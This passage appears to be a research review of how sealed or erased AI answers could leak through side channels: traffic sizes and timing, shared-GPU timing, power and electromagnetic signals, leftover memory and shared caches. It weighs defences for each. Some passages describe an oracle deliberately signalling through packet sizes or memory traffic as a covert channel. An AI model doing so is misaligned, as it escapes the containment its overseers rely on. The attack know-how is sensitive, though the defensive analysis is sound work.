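The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags fewer conversations usually has higher precision and lower recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and a random one would score about 50% here.

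The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 exceeded 98%, but their results table shows only 13.) Mistral Large reached 100.0%, Claude 3 Haiku scored 91.2%, three Gemini models scored 82–84%, and Amazon's Nova Lite was lowest at 71.2%. Packet sizes were usually more informative than the time gaps between packets. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100.0% and gaps alone gave at most 64.3%.

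In an extended test on GPT-4o with 121,111 conversations, the classifiers scored higher with more training data. Varying the randomness of the model's word choice had no statistically significant effect.

### Why a rare topic produces false alarms

Nearly half of the conversations in the main experiment were about money laundering. Hardly any would be in real traffic, so the observer's task would be much harder there.

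Suppose an observer monitors a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering. The classifier correctly flags 50 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every 2,343 of the unrelated ones, which produces 427 false alarms. Of the 477 conversations flagged, only 50 are about money laundering, a precision of 10.5%.

McDonald and Bar Or made the same kind of projection, assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. At 50% recall, they project 100% precision for eight models and exactly 10.5% for four others, including OpenAI's o1-mini. The two groups probably differ by a single false alarm in a test set of about 2,343 questions, a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions.

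The projections of 100% are therefore much less certain than they look. With no false alarms among 2,343 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 780, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example above, that would mean about 1,280 false alarms and a precision below 4%. When the target conversations are this rare, the test was too small to distinguish a nearly perfect detector from one whose alarms are usually wrong. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's announcement of the findings, says an eavesdropper would get "no false alarms" but adds that the precision figures are projections limited by the volume and diversity of the data.

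McDonald and Bar Or name other limits. Real traffic is noisier and more varied than theirs, which could make detection harder. Detection could be easier in conversations with several turns, which they did not test, or if an attacker watched the same user repeatedly. The results also don't show whether a classifier could tell money laundering from a related subject such as tax evasion, because the target questions were close paraphrases of one another and the comparison questions were a random mixture.

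### What padding, batching and decoys achieve

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Countermeasure | Main cost | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: add random text to each message | More data to send | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching: send five tokens at a time | Text appears in lumps | 98.2% | 94.8% |
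| Decoys: inject fake packets at random intervals | Two to three times the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Other models benefited more. Batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Decoys cut the packet-size score on Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but had no effect for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Batching tokens reduces the leak but doesn't close it. Suppose an observer can distinguish eight token lengths. Each token then leaks at most log2(8), or 3 bits, so a 200-token answer leaks at most 600 bits. If tokens are sent in batches of five, the observer sees only the total length of each batch, which can take 36 values. Each batch then leaks at most 5.2 bits, and the whole answer at most about 207. This rough count ignores timing.

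McDonald and Bar Or consider padding good enough in practice, even though the score is still 92.9%, because the topic is rare. In their main experiment, Microsoft's unpadded version of GPT-4o-mini scored 93.4%, but its projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%. An eavesdropper looking for one conversation in 10,000 would get almost nothing but false alarms.

How much padding helps also depends on what the timing reveals. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of ten medical or ten legal topics a conversation concerned. On GPT-4o's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model), the classifiers were right 73% of the time for medical topics and 81% for legal ones. In a simulation, padding left them only timing patterns to work from, and their accuracy on GPT-4o fell to 10–11%, no better than guessing. DeepSeek's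 model often produces several tokens at once, in groups whose size an observer can infer. For that model, padding reduced accuracy only from 94% to 73% for medical topics and from 89% to 54% for legal ones.

Designers of privacy tools for web browsing had already faced this problem. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes a re-examination of nine defences, most of which gave less protection than claimed. Attackers used timing when one defence made every packet the same length, and they used packet sizes and directions when another added random delays.

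Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate hides both the packet sizes and the gaps between packets. Carlini and Nasr calculated how much traffic and delay this would add for a chatbot if the server sent an empty message whenever no token was ready. One message every 10 milliseconds causes essentially no delay but increases traffic by 50–300%. One every 80 milliseconds adds less than 10% to the traffic and delays each token by 4–13 milliseconds. That is much less extra traffic than for web browsing, where *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) puts the increase at over 100% and calls the method impractical. But if the stream stops when the answer ends, its duration still reveals the answer's total length, the only information the attack in *Time Will Tell* needed.

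### Which providers added protection

The web company Cloudflare added random padding to its AI products in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues contacted it, and described the change in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

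*NetEcho* surveyed seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. It names Cloudflare as the only company that claimed to pad API traffic. This conflicts with the August date for OpenAI's fix, perhaps because its data predates the fix.

Whisper Leak also found that an API's protection can be lost when another company passes the text on. A company that builds a chatbot on a protected API often sends the text to its users one token at a time, without padding. On one such chatbot, built on GPT, the classifiers identified the medical topic 92% of the time, even though the upstream service grouped its tokens.

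Across six such set-ups, the researchers report recovering 95% of conversations, but they count a reconstruction as a success if it is at least 50% similar to the original. That threshold is low, since on the medical data the example replies they started from already averaged 86% similarity in meaning. The gain in exact wording is better evidence. On the GPT-based chatbot, letter-by-letter similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.85.

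*SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that by August 2026, padding and batching by several providers had made the method of Weiss and colleagues ineffective. People who run their own models don't automatically get that protection. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models on their own server. Their classifiers identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the kind of request, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy.

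Where protection exists, customers may be able to turn it off. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for programmers, describes padding that is on by default, but programmers can disable it to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI.

### When an erased answer crosses a network

If an erased answer never leaves the machine that produced it, a network observer has no packets to measure. The leak returns if the system sends the answer to remote storage, copies it to a backup in another building or passes it to a remote grader. An engineer might well trust those internal links and not pad the traffic on them.

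The chatbot results don't transfer directly to counterfactual oracles. Whisper Leak reveals the topic of a conversation, but the question put to an oracle is often public, so its topic tells an observer nothing new. But an observer who knows the question only has to choose between a few possible answers, rather than find one conversation among 10,000, so the false alarms that protect chatbot users no longer help much. Padding that is safe enough for a chatbot may therefore not be enough to protect an erased answer.

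*Time Will Tell* reports the closest measurement, a 74.7% success rate for verdicts. If an observer could guess a sealed yes-or-no answer with that accuracy, whichever answer it was, the leak would be log2(2 × 0.747), or about 0.58 bits out of a possible 1, on the worst-case measure of Issa and colleagues. Mutual information, the average measure, would be about 0.18 bits if the two answers were equally likely.

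An erased answer is easier to protect in one respect. Nobody is waiting to read it, so the system can send it as one file instead of streaming it. In the 200-token example, an observer would then see only the total length, which cuts the limit on leaked information from 600 bits to about 10. Padding every file to the same size cuts it to zero, and sending the file at a fixed time of day hides when the model finished. At one erased answer a day, 100-kilobyte files would add up to 3 megabytes a month. The system has to pad the file after any compression, since compressed size depends on the content, and cut off any answer that exceeds the fixed file size.

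If a remote grader is a language model that streams its reasoning, the length and timing of its reply may also depend on the answer it is grading. Pouryousef and colleagues found a related leak in teams of AI agents that called a remote model. Using only encrypted traffic, their classifiers identified, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. The tasks remained detectable from a single agent's traffic. A grader that returns a fixed-length score after a fixed delay would avoid this leak.

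Equal-sized files also protect against an oracle that tries to communicate on purpose. In a stream, the oracle's choice of words sets the packet sizes, and 600 bits is enough for 75 characters of plain text. *SkillWatermark* describes prompts that deliberately make an AI agent's traffic carry information, turning the side channel into a covert channel. If the answer is sent as one fixed-size file at a fixed time, the oracle's choice of words doesn't affect anything visible on the network. Another program on the same server might still be able to time the computation.

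## Shared servers: what timing and power reveal about another user's output

Padding an erased answer to a fixed size hides its length from anyone watching the network, but the model still takes longer to write a long answer than a short one. Cloud companies rent out chips in the same server to different customers, so another customer's program may be running there while the model writes. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what that customer could learn.

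In the experiments, two customers each have their own GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large AI models). No direct link connects the two GPUs, and each has its own processors, caches and memory. One customer, the observer, has an ordinary account, cannot read the other customer's data and sends no requests to the other customer's model. It only measures how long its own GPU takes to read its own data.

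### Why separate GPUs still compete

Both GPUs also use the server's main memory, or host memory. Their requests go through the same memory controller, a circuit that can handle limited traffic at a time. When one GPU keeps the controller busy, the other waits longer for its data. The observer can tell when the neighbour is active, and for how long, by timing its own reads.

How widely the traffic is spread across memory matters more than how much of it there is. Before a GPU can access host memory, the IOMMU must translate the address and check that the GPU may use it. The IOMMU caches recent translations and looks up the rest in tables stored in host memory. A GPU that writes to many pages (small blocks of memory) triggers many lookups, and each lookup adds traffic at the controller. When the neighbour moved 4 gigabytes a second within a small region of memory, the observer's reads took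 about as long as when the neighbour was idle. The same traffic spread over a large region slowed the reads by about 80 nanoseconds, enough to tell the two cases apart every time.

A language model produces this kind of traffic when it is too large for its GPU and keeps part of itself in host memory, which is called offloading. Song and colleagues measured one offloaded model that received about 8 gigabytes a second from host memory and wrote about 1 gigabyte a second back. Their controlled tests suggest that only the writes to host memory slow the observer appreciably. These writes continue for as long as the model is producing tokens, so the duration of the slowdown can be used to estimate the answer's length.

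### Answer lengths and refusals

In the main test, the researchers set the length of each answer themselves. They learned the relationship between duration and length on one running copy of a model, then used it to estimate lengths on a fresh copy. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means the two lists are in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Across five models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the correlation was at least 0.95.

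It was weaker when the model could stop by itself, at 0.71 to 0.80. Even that workload was somewhat artificial, because about two-thirds of the answers hit the 256-token limit.

All these correlations come from runs in which the software could tell where one answer ended and the next began. It could do this in six of nine fresh copies of the three larger models. In the others, slow drift in the observer's read times made the software miss answers or split them into pieces. The method also failed when requests came a second or less apart or when the model wrote two answers at once, both of which are constant on a busy commercial service. Host memory had to be under load already, or the observer had to create the load, which an operator could notice. When the task was only to sort answers into short, medium and long, timing did no better than a crude measure of activity on most models.

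The same durations can show whether a model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, so guessing scores 0.5. For a yes-or-no flag, the worst-case measure of Issa and colleagues equals log2(2 × balanced accuracy), which is at most 1 bit.

| Model | Result on fresh copies | Balanced accuracy | Leak from the flag |
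|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Worked in the one copy reported | 0.955 | 0.93 bits |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Worked in two of three | 0.65 and 0.82 | 0.38 and 0.71 bits |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Separated the answers cleanly in one of three | About 0.5 | About 0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | No difference in duration to detect | – | 0 |

Mistral refused only two of 22 requests that broke its rules and answered the rest at full length. Llama's refusals took 90 to 120 seconds less than its answers, but the method still failed. The 0.955 figure is therefore the best case, and it comes from the smallest model, tested on 44 prompts.

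### The production system that did not leak

Song and colleagues also looked for a leak in an unmodified production system, the serving program vLLM with an add-on called LMCache. LMCache moves the key-value cache into host memory. This cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. They tested four workloads, including one with 48 simultaneous requests. The observer was no better than guessing at detecting activity, scoring between 0.495 and 0.497 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

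The likely explanation is that this system writes to host memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and leaves the controller idle most of the time. In a test with artificial traffic, a steady stream of 50 gigabytes a second scored 0.85, and bursts with the same peak scored 0.54. But the bursts carried far less data on average, so either the pauses or the lower average could explain the lower score.

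In a further sweep, nothing leaked when writes averaged less than about 2 gigabytes a second. Song and colleagues call that sweep only indicative, and elsewhere they detected a small offloaded model that wrote less than 1 gigabyte a second. The production system also ran on a different server from the models that leaked their answer lengths. SGLang, a second serving program, leaked lengths with a correlation of 0.996 when it kept part of the model in host memory and wrote to it steadily. An operator therefore can't assume that a server is safe just because it runs well-known software.

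### How the researchers located the cause

The clearest evidence that the memory controller is responsible comes from a server with two of them. Without GPU activity, a read took the observer 845 nanoseconds. Activity on a GPU that used the same controller as the observer added 336 nanoseconds, while activity on a GPU that used the other controller added 0.3. When the researchers moved the observer to the other controller, the added delays were 381 and 0.3 nanoseconds, respectively. This also ruled out the possibility that the distant GPU had been inactive in the first test, since the same GPU caused the 381-nanosecond delay in the second.

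The researchers switched the IOMMU off and on again on their workstation to test the role of address lookups. The score for detecting widely spread traffic fell from at least 0.87 to 0.57 with the IOMMU off, then rose to 1.00 with it back on. The two GPUs had separate IOMMUs, so they could not have been competing for the same stored translations. A job that did only arithmetic and didn't use host memory gave almost no signal.

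The evidence is weaker for address lookups than for the controller. Nobody observed the lookups directly, and switching off the IOMMU may change the data path in other ways. The researchers also could not repeat this test on the other two servers, which they did not administer.

### Two defences

An operator can defend against this leak by putting customers who don't trust each other on separate controllers, since the signal nearly disappeared in the test with two controllers. Song and colleagues did not measure the downsides of this restriction.

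In the other defence, a program keeps using the same large region of memory whatever it is doing. The test used artificial transfers in which the secret was the size of the region. Without the defence, an observer identified the secret with a balanced accuracy of 0.96. With 64 megabytes of padding, accuracy fell to 0.70, even though the observer had retrained on padded traffic. With 256 megabytes, it fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. How much the defence slows the program and how much extra energy it uses are unknown.

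The researchers did not test whether this padding hides the length of a model's answers. It would do so only if the extra traffic continued for a fixed time after the answer was complete. Switching off the IOMMU would also weaken the signal, but it would do more harm than good, because the IOMMU confines each GPU to the memory it may use.

### From correlations to bits

In the test with natural stopping, answers were 7 to 256 tokens long. With 250 possible lengths, an observer who measured every length perfectly would learn at most log2(250), or about 8 bits, from each answer.

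Less accurate measurements leak less information, and a drop in correlation from 0.99 to 0.75 shrinks the leak by much more than it might seem. If lengths and durations followed a two-dimensional bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.99 would correspond to about 2.9 bits of mutual information per answer, and correlations of 0.71 to 0.80 to between 0.5 and 0.8 bits. These are only rough estimates, because real answer lengths don't follow a bell curve, especially when most of them hit a limit. By these estimates, letting the model stop by itself removed about three-quarters of the leak. An observer may still be able to tell a bare "no" from a long warning. These figures don't give the probability of a leak, which also depends on whether somebody rents the neighbouring GPU, watches it at the right time and cares about the answer.

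Song and colleagues also built a covert channel, in which a program on one GPU deliberately switches its memory traffic on and off so that a program on another can read the pattern. It carried 20 bits a second, enough to send 1,500 characters of plain text in ten minutes. The first full test had no errors in 512 bits. In repeat tests, 1–2% of the bits were wrong, which would leave 17 or 18 usable bits a second after ideal error correction. At 100 bits a second, the error rate rose to about 9%, and by the same calculation only about 56 bits a second would be usable.

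The rate of 20 bits a second requires a cooperating sender that can run its own code on the first GPU. Tampered software on the oracle's machine could do this, but an oracle that only writes answers could not. If the oracle signalled through the length of its answers instead, with 250 possible lengths and an observer who never misread one, it would need about 1,500 answers to send the same 12,000 bits.

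### Power use depends on the data

A computation leaves physical traces in a chip's power use as well as its timing. Whenever a bit switches between 0 and 1, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, which takes current. A multiplication can therefore draw more or less power depending on the numbers being multiplied.

Security researchers first exploited this on smart cards, the chips in bank cards, which draw their power from the card reader, so anyone who controls the reader can measure the current. In 1999 Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed in *Differential Power Analysis* that statistical analysis of many such measurements could reveal a card's secret key.

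Later attacks did not need physical access to the hardware, because many processors report their own energy use to software. *Software-based Power Attacks* (Oberhuber, 2024), a lecture at Graz University of Technology, showed that these reports differ measurably with the instruction, the values it works on and whether the data was already in a cache. The 2021 PLATYPUS attack used such reports to recover encryption keys without special privileges, and Linux then restricted access to the reports.

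Restricting access to power readings does not fully close the channel. A processor lowers its clock speed as it nears its power limit, so a computation can take longer when its data requires more power to process. *Hertzbleed*, a 2022 study cited by Song and colleagues, showed that this turns a power leak into a timing leak on ordinary processors. An observer can then learn about a secret using only a clock, even if the program takes the same number of steps for every secret.

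The data an AI chip processes can have a large effect on its power use. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, and changed only the numbers in the matrices. Power use varied by up to 67%. In *Hot Pixels* (2023), the clock speed of an Apple M1's graphics processor fell steadily as the number of 1s in the data increased, with a correlation of −0.96.

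Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026), in *ZYFA*, found the same kind of effect while trying to make language models run faster on AMD's MI355X chip. The chip ran at 2.34 gigahertz on constant numbers and at 1.91 to 1.97 gigahertz on random ones, although the instructions were identical. A job that took ten seconds at the higher speed would take about twelve at the lower one. The cause appears to be a fast-acting limit on current, since the chip stayed below its overall power limit.

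None of these three tests compared one written answer with another. Constant and random numbers are extreme cases, and two ordinary answers of equal length would probably differ by much less. But the tests show that an oracle machine's running time could still vary even if it takes a fixed number of steps. A rule for masking its running time should therefore fix the elapsed time rather than the number of steps.

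### What power readings from AI chips have recovered

Most published attacks of this kind have recovered facts about the model. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used GPU power and temperature readings visible to an ordinary account to work out details of a model's architecture, such as its layers and attention heads, but did not recover text. When an answer is erased, the model's identity is rarely worth hiding, because the people who run the oracle know which model they are using and may have published it.

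Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, went further by looking for information about a user. They studied models that compress earlier text into a fixed-size set of numbers, called the recurrent state, which affects how the model processes later text. Their model was also a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The earlier text influenced which subnetworks handled the later tokens, and therefore how long the GPU was busy.

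The model ran in an isolated partition of an A100. The observer had an ordinary account outside the partition and could read only the power use of the whole GPU, once every 20 milliseconds. The private texts were comments by fictional authors, and the model then processed public text that was the same for everyone. The researchers used the power readings to estimate the ages of 60 authors with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age every time. In a version closer to a real service, the error was 9.6 years.

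This leak crosses a boundary that is supposed to separate customers, but it is weak. Each author required more than five minutes of scheduled measurement, with many repeated requests and a calibration in the same session. Age is also a property of the input text, and the experiment did not recover anything the model wrote.

Fu and colleagues learned much more from a second set-up, in which they attached measuring equipment to a programmable chip running one step of a model's computation. The chip always performed the same operations at the same times, and only the secret numbers changed. From the chip's power use, the researchers correctly identified one private fact with four possible values for 51 of 64 people, where guessing would get about 16 right. When they replaced the secret numbers with public ones, they got 18 right. On the worst-case measure, 51 out of 64 means a leak of at least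 1.7 bits out of a possible 2.

A fixed schedule therefore hides timing but not power use. But this second test made the observer's job easier than it would usually be. The chip ran slowly, and each recording averaged many repetitions of the same computation, whereas an oracle normally writes an erased answer once.

Fu and colleagues advise operators to treat a shared GPU's power readings as customer data. NVIDIA had already recommended turning off these readings on partitioned GPUs after *Energon*. But on the researchers' own server, a program with no special privileges could still read the whole chip's power use from within a small partition.

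Other leaks across GPU boundaries have mostly revealed the length of a text or the identity of a model. *PAGE404* (2026) describes estimating the lengths of a prompt and its answer from delays in moving data between memories. The test covered 20 prompts on one small model, and the observer had to know which model it was. Fu and colleagues also describe *Veiled Pathways* (2024), which identified the language model that a neighbour was running. One exception is *MoEcho* (2025), which reconstructed generated text by inferring which subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model were active. Neither Song and colleagues' timing channel nor any of the power measurements described here recovered generated text.

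### Electromagnetic signals and the words themselves

The changing currents in a chip also produce electromagnetic signals, which researchers were using to attack smart cards by 2001. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recovered a language model's words from these signals. The model, a small version of Meta's Llama, ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. They fixed a probe to the circuit board at the processor and recorded the signals during the step in which the model scores every possible next token.

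The system identified the word 97.2% of the time when it was one of 50 health and privacy terms the system was trained on. This leaks about 5.6 bits per word, almost the maximum for 50 equally likely words. When the system had to choose from the model's whole vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it identified the same trained words 94.3% of the time.

The method was much less exact with words it had not been trained on. The correct word was among the top 100 candidates 67% of the time but practically never among the top five. The candidates often had related meanings, so an observer might learn that the answer was about medicine without learning what it was. This inexactness offers less protection if an oracle's question allows only "yes" or "no", because the observer can train on both words in advance.

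The conditions favoured the observer. The researchers held the processor at a constant speed, used a signal from the computer to line up the recordings, and always had the model output the target word second in a two-word reply. Training took about 1,700 recordings per word. Data-centre GPUs run faster and do far more work in parallel, and Alhalawani and colleagues leave them to future research. Earlier electromagnetic attacks on GPUs recovered the weights of neural networks, not generated text.

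Alhalawani and colleagues suggest shielding, which would weaken the signal, and performing the calculations in a random order, which would make recordings harder to compare. They did not test either defense. For a machine in a locked room, the main concern is someone who can get close enough to place a probe, such as a repair technician.

A program on the same machine can sometimes recover words without a probe. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes how an observer can infer input and output tokens from activity in the processor's cache, even if a GPU does most of the model's computation. *SLAC* (2026) reports recovering both prompt keywords and responses through a cache that the main processor and the GPU share on Apple chips. In both cases, the leak occurs because the entries the model looks up in its vocabulary table depend directly on the words.

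## Data left in GPU memory and shared caches

An observer can learn an answer from timing and power only while the machine is working, but copies of the answer can last much longer. Programs rarely erase memory when they finish with it, because erasing takes time and a later program will usually overwrite it. Engineers use the term "remanence" for the persistence of data that was supposed to be gone. The software that runs a model also deliberately keeps some intermediate results so it can answer later requests faster.

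### LeftoverLocals

A GPU has a small, fast workspace called local memory, where programs put numbers they need repeatedly. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that GPUs from several companies did not clear this workspace between programs, so the next program could read whatever the last one had left. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the flaw (CVE-2023-4969) in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected, and Trail of Bits did not find the flaw in Intel's.

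Researchers had found similar leaks in NVIDIA's GPUs years earlier, which may be why the company had already dealt with the problem. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists several such leaks, including one that let a program recover images from other programs. Vendors have since patched many of them.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop GPU, each call to the GPU exposed about 5.5 megabytes, which is all of the chip's local memory. Across the test model's roughly 33 layers, this came to about 181 megabytes per query. Much of this was pieces of the model's weights. Only about 4 kilobytes revealed the answer. These were the numbers from which the model's last layer calculates the next word, and anyone who has them and a copy of the same public model can work out that word.

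In the demonstration, a program reconstructed another user's chat on the same machine, and could do so even when the two ran in separate containers, which are supposed to isolate programs from each other. Trail of Bits called the reconstruction highly precise but published a recording of it rather than an error rate. Some words were missing or repeated, and in one place the reconstruction had "Facebook" in a text that named companies such as Google and Amazon. The researchers had replaced one of the chat program's calculation routines with a more standard one that left the useful numbers in local memory. They believed a more complex method would work without that change but did not demonstrate it.

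The 4 kilobytes that reveal the word are about one part in 45,000 of the exposed data, so a wipe could clear 99.99% of the data and still miss those 4 kilobytes.

A wipe also has to happen before another program can run. One set of AMD drivers cleared local memory after each job but queued the wipe as a separate job, so another user's program could run before it. Trail of Bits advises vendors to make the calculation and the wipe a single step that nothing can interrupt.

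### Fixes for leftover GPU data

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, expected a fix to need cooperation from chip makers, library authors and application programmers. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its newest processors, the A17 and M3, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still appeared to leak. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Imagination had released a fix in December 2023.

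AMD took longer to address the leak. Its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that prevents programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the GPU's registers (tiny stores for the numbers in use) between programs. Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* describes a Linux component that also clears local memory. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024, and in July 2025 it was still promising updates for some Windows cards by that October.

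The mode is off by default, so installing the update alone does not protect an operator. AMD expects the mode to slow down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes a second leak, from registers, which has the same remedy. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes a third, involving global memory, the GPU's main store. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel fixed this third leak, and AMD does not believe it affected products using ROCm, the company's software for AI and scientific computing.

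An observer can exploit LeftoverLocals only by running a program on the same GPU while the model is writing. Trail of Bits thought large cloud companies were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that allowed this, but could not confirm it. An oracle with a GPU to itself would avoid the problem as long as nobody could install other software on the machine.

### Copies in main memory

Text also passes through the computer's main memory, even if a GPU does much of the calculation. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a unique random code in each prompt, then searched the memory of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. After one request, they found 13 or 14 copies of the prompt. After twelve users had taken turns, the researchers could still recover text from 11 of them, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 megabytes.

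The leftover data came from several steps in the program rather than a single bug. The program copies the text when it unpacks a request, when it inserts the text into a template, and whenever the text outgrows its space and has to move. When it no longer needs a copy, it marks the memory as free without erasing it.

The researchers then changed the program to erase the data in many of the places they had identified. The leftover data fell by 69%, to about 3.4 megabytes in 78 copies, but those copies still included text from 11 of the 12 users, the same number as before. The difficulty was finding every copy rather than speed, since erasing the model's stored intermediate results changed response times by less than 0.6%.

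Moving part of the calculation to a GPU still left nine copies in main memory, and all nine remained after ten seconds without activity. After the researchers shut the program down, they found no copies in the memory it had been using, but the operating system may not have overwritten the physical memory.

Ibrahim and colleagues tracked prompts but did not track answers. Answers probably leave copies too, because the software handles them similarly, assembling them piece by piece and packaging them for delivery. Reading these copies requires a program running under the same user account as the model. On a sealed machine, that would most likely mean an administrator or tampered software.

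### Memory without power

A computer's main memory keeps its contents briefly after the power is cut, because each bit is a small electric charge that drains away gradually once the machine stops refreshing it. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues found that the computers they tested lost everything within about 2.5 to 35 seconds at normal operating temperature. Memory chips cooled to −50°C typically lost less than 1% of their bits in ten minutes, and chips in liquid nitrogen lost only 0.17% in an hour. The team recovered disk encryption keys from the remaining data, a technique that became known as a cold-boot attack.

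Newer memory tends to lose its contents faster after the power is cut, and later computers scramble data before storing it. But scrambling was meant to reduce electrical noise, and *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues, 2017) showed that it gave little protection to the DDR4 memory then in use. Memory encryption works much better because the key exists only inside the processor and is lost when the power goes off. AMD's server processors have offered it since 2017 and Intel's since 2021.

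Data-centre GPUs are also harder targets because their memory is usually built into the same package as the chip, so nobody can quickly unplug it and move it to another machine. A simple precaution for an oracle's main memory is to leave the machine unplugged at room temperature for several minutes before anyone opens it.

### Why deleting a file does not erase it

A disk keeps its contents without power. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that records where the file is, and the data stays until something overwrites it.

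In the United States, the usual standard for erasing storage is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, from September 2025, defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. It describes three methods:

- **Clear** protects against simple recovery tools, for example by overwriting every location that ordinary software can address.
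- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, while usually leaving the device usable.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection and also makes the device unusable, for example by shredding or melting it.

An organisation chooses a method according to how sensitive the data is, then checks and records the result. The 2025 edition mostly refers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for the technical details of each type of device. Ordinary deletion doesn't meet even the lowest level because simple recovery tools can still find the data.

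Overwriting one file is not reliable either. To spread wear evenly, a solid-state drive writes the new version to a different place and may keep the old one in an area that ordinary software cannot reach. Cryptographic erasure works well for an oracle operator who wants to destroy one erased answer and keep the others. The system encrypts each answer under its own key before storing it, and later destroys the key. NIST accepts this method if the encryption is strong and no copy of the key survives, so the operator must also check backups for the key.

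### What the key-value cache keeps

The key-value cache holds two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing every later token. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, these take up 128 kilobytes per token, so a 200-token answer, about a kilobyte of text, occupies about 26 megabytes. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers have reconstructed prompts from such stored state, so the cache in effect holds another copy of the answer.

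Many services keep the cache after a request ends, because requests often begin with the same text. A company's chatbot might start every conversation with the same 2,000 words of instructions. The service can process them for one customer and reuse the results for the next. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated that between 9% and 63% of material could be reused across different users, depending on the set of prompts.

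The match has to start at the first token because each token's stored numbers depend on all the tokens before it. After processing "Will the treatment work in children?", the system can reuse the results for the first five words when it processes "Will the treatment work in adults?". If the first word were different, it couldn't reuse any of the stored results for the words that follow.

Reuse makes the reply start sooner. On a 9-billion-parameter model, Ibrahim and colleagues measured about 47 milliseconds to the first token when the text was in the cache and 1,150 when it was not. With 50 requests of each kind, they could perfectly separate cached from uncached requests on all four models they tested, even over an ordinary internet connection. If a service shares its cache among customers, a customer who gets an unusually fast reply to a text they have never sent before can therefore tell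 that someone else has sent it.

Cached data lasts from about five minutes to 24 hours, depending on the provider, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). Some systems spread the cache over GPU memory, main memory and solid-state drives, so parts of it may survive a shutdown.

The cache stores answers as well as prompts. When a user continues a conversation, the software normally sends the earlier messages back to the model, so the previous answer becomes part of the new prompt. Nobody continues the conversation in an erased episode, but a language model grading the answer would have to read it as part of a prompt, which would put the answer in the grader's cache. The simple numerical grader that Dai proposed avoids this because it has no such cache.

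The llama.cpp program can also save a conversation's cache to disk. Ibrahim and colleagues found that one authorised user could load another user's saved conversation in all 200 trials. In 126 of them, the model then repeated a secret from that conversation. The server checked that each user was allowed to connect, but not who owned the file.

### Which services shared their caches

Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They compared reply times for new random texts with those for texts whose beginning another account had just sent. They counted a difference as real only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

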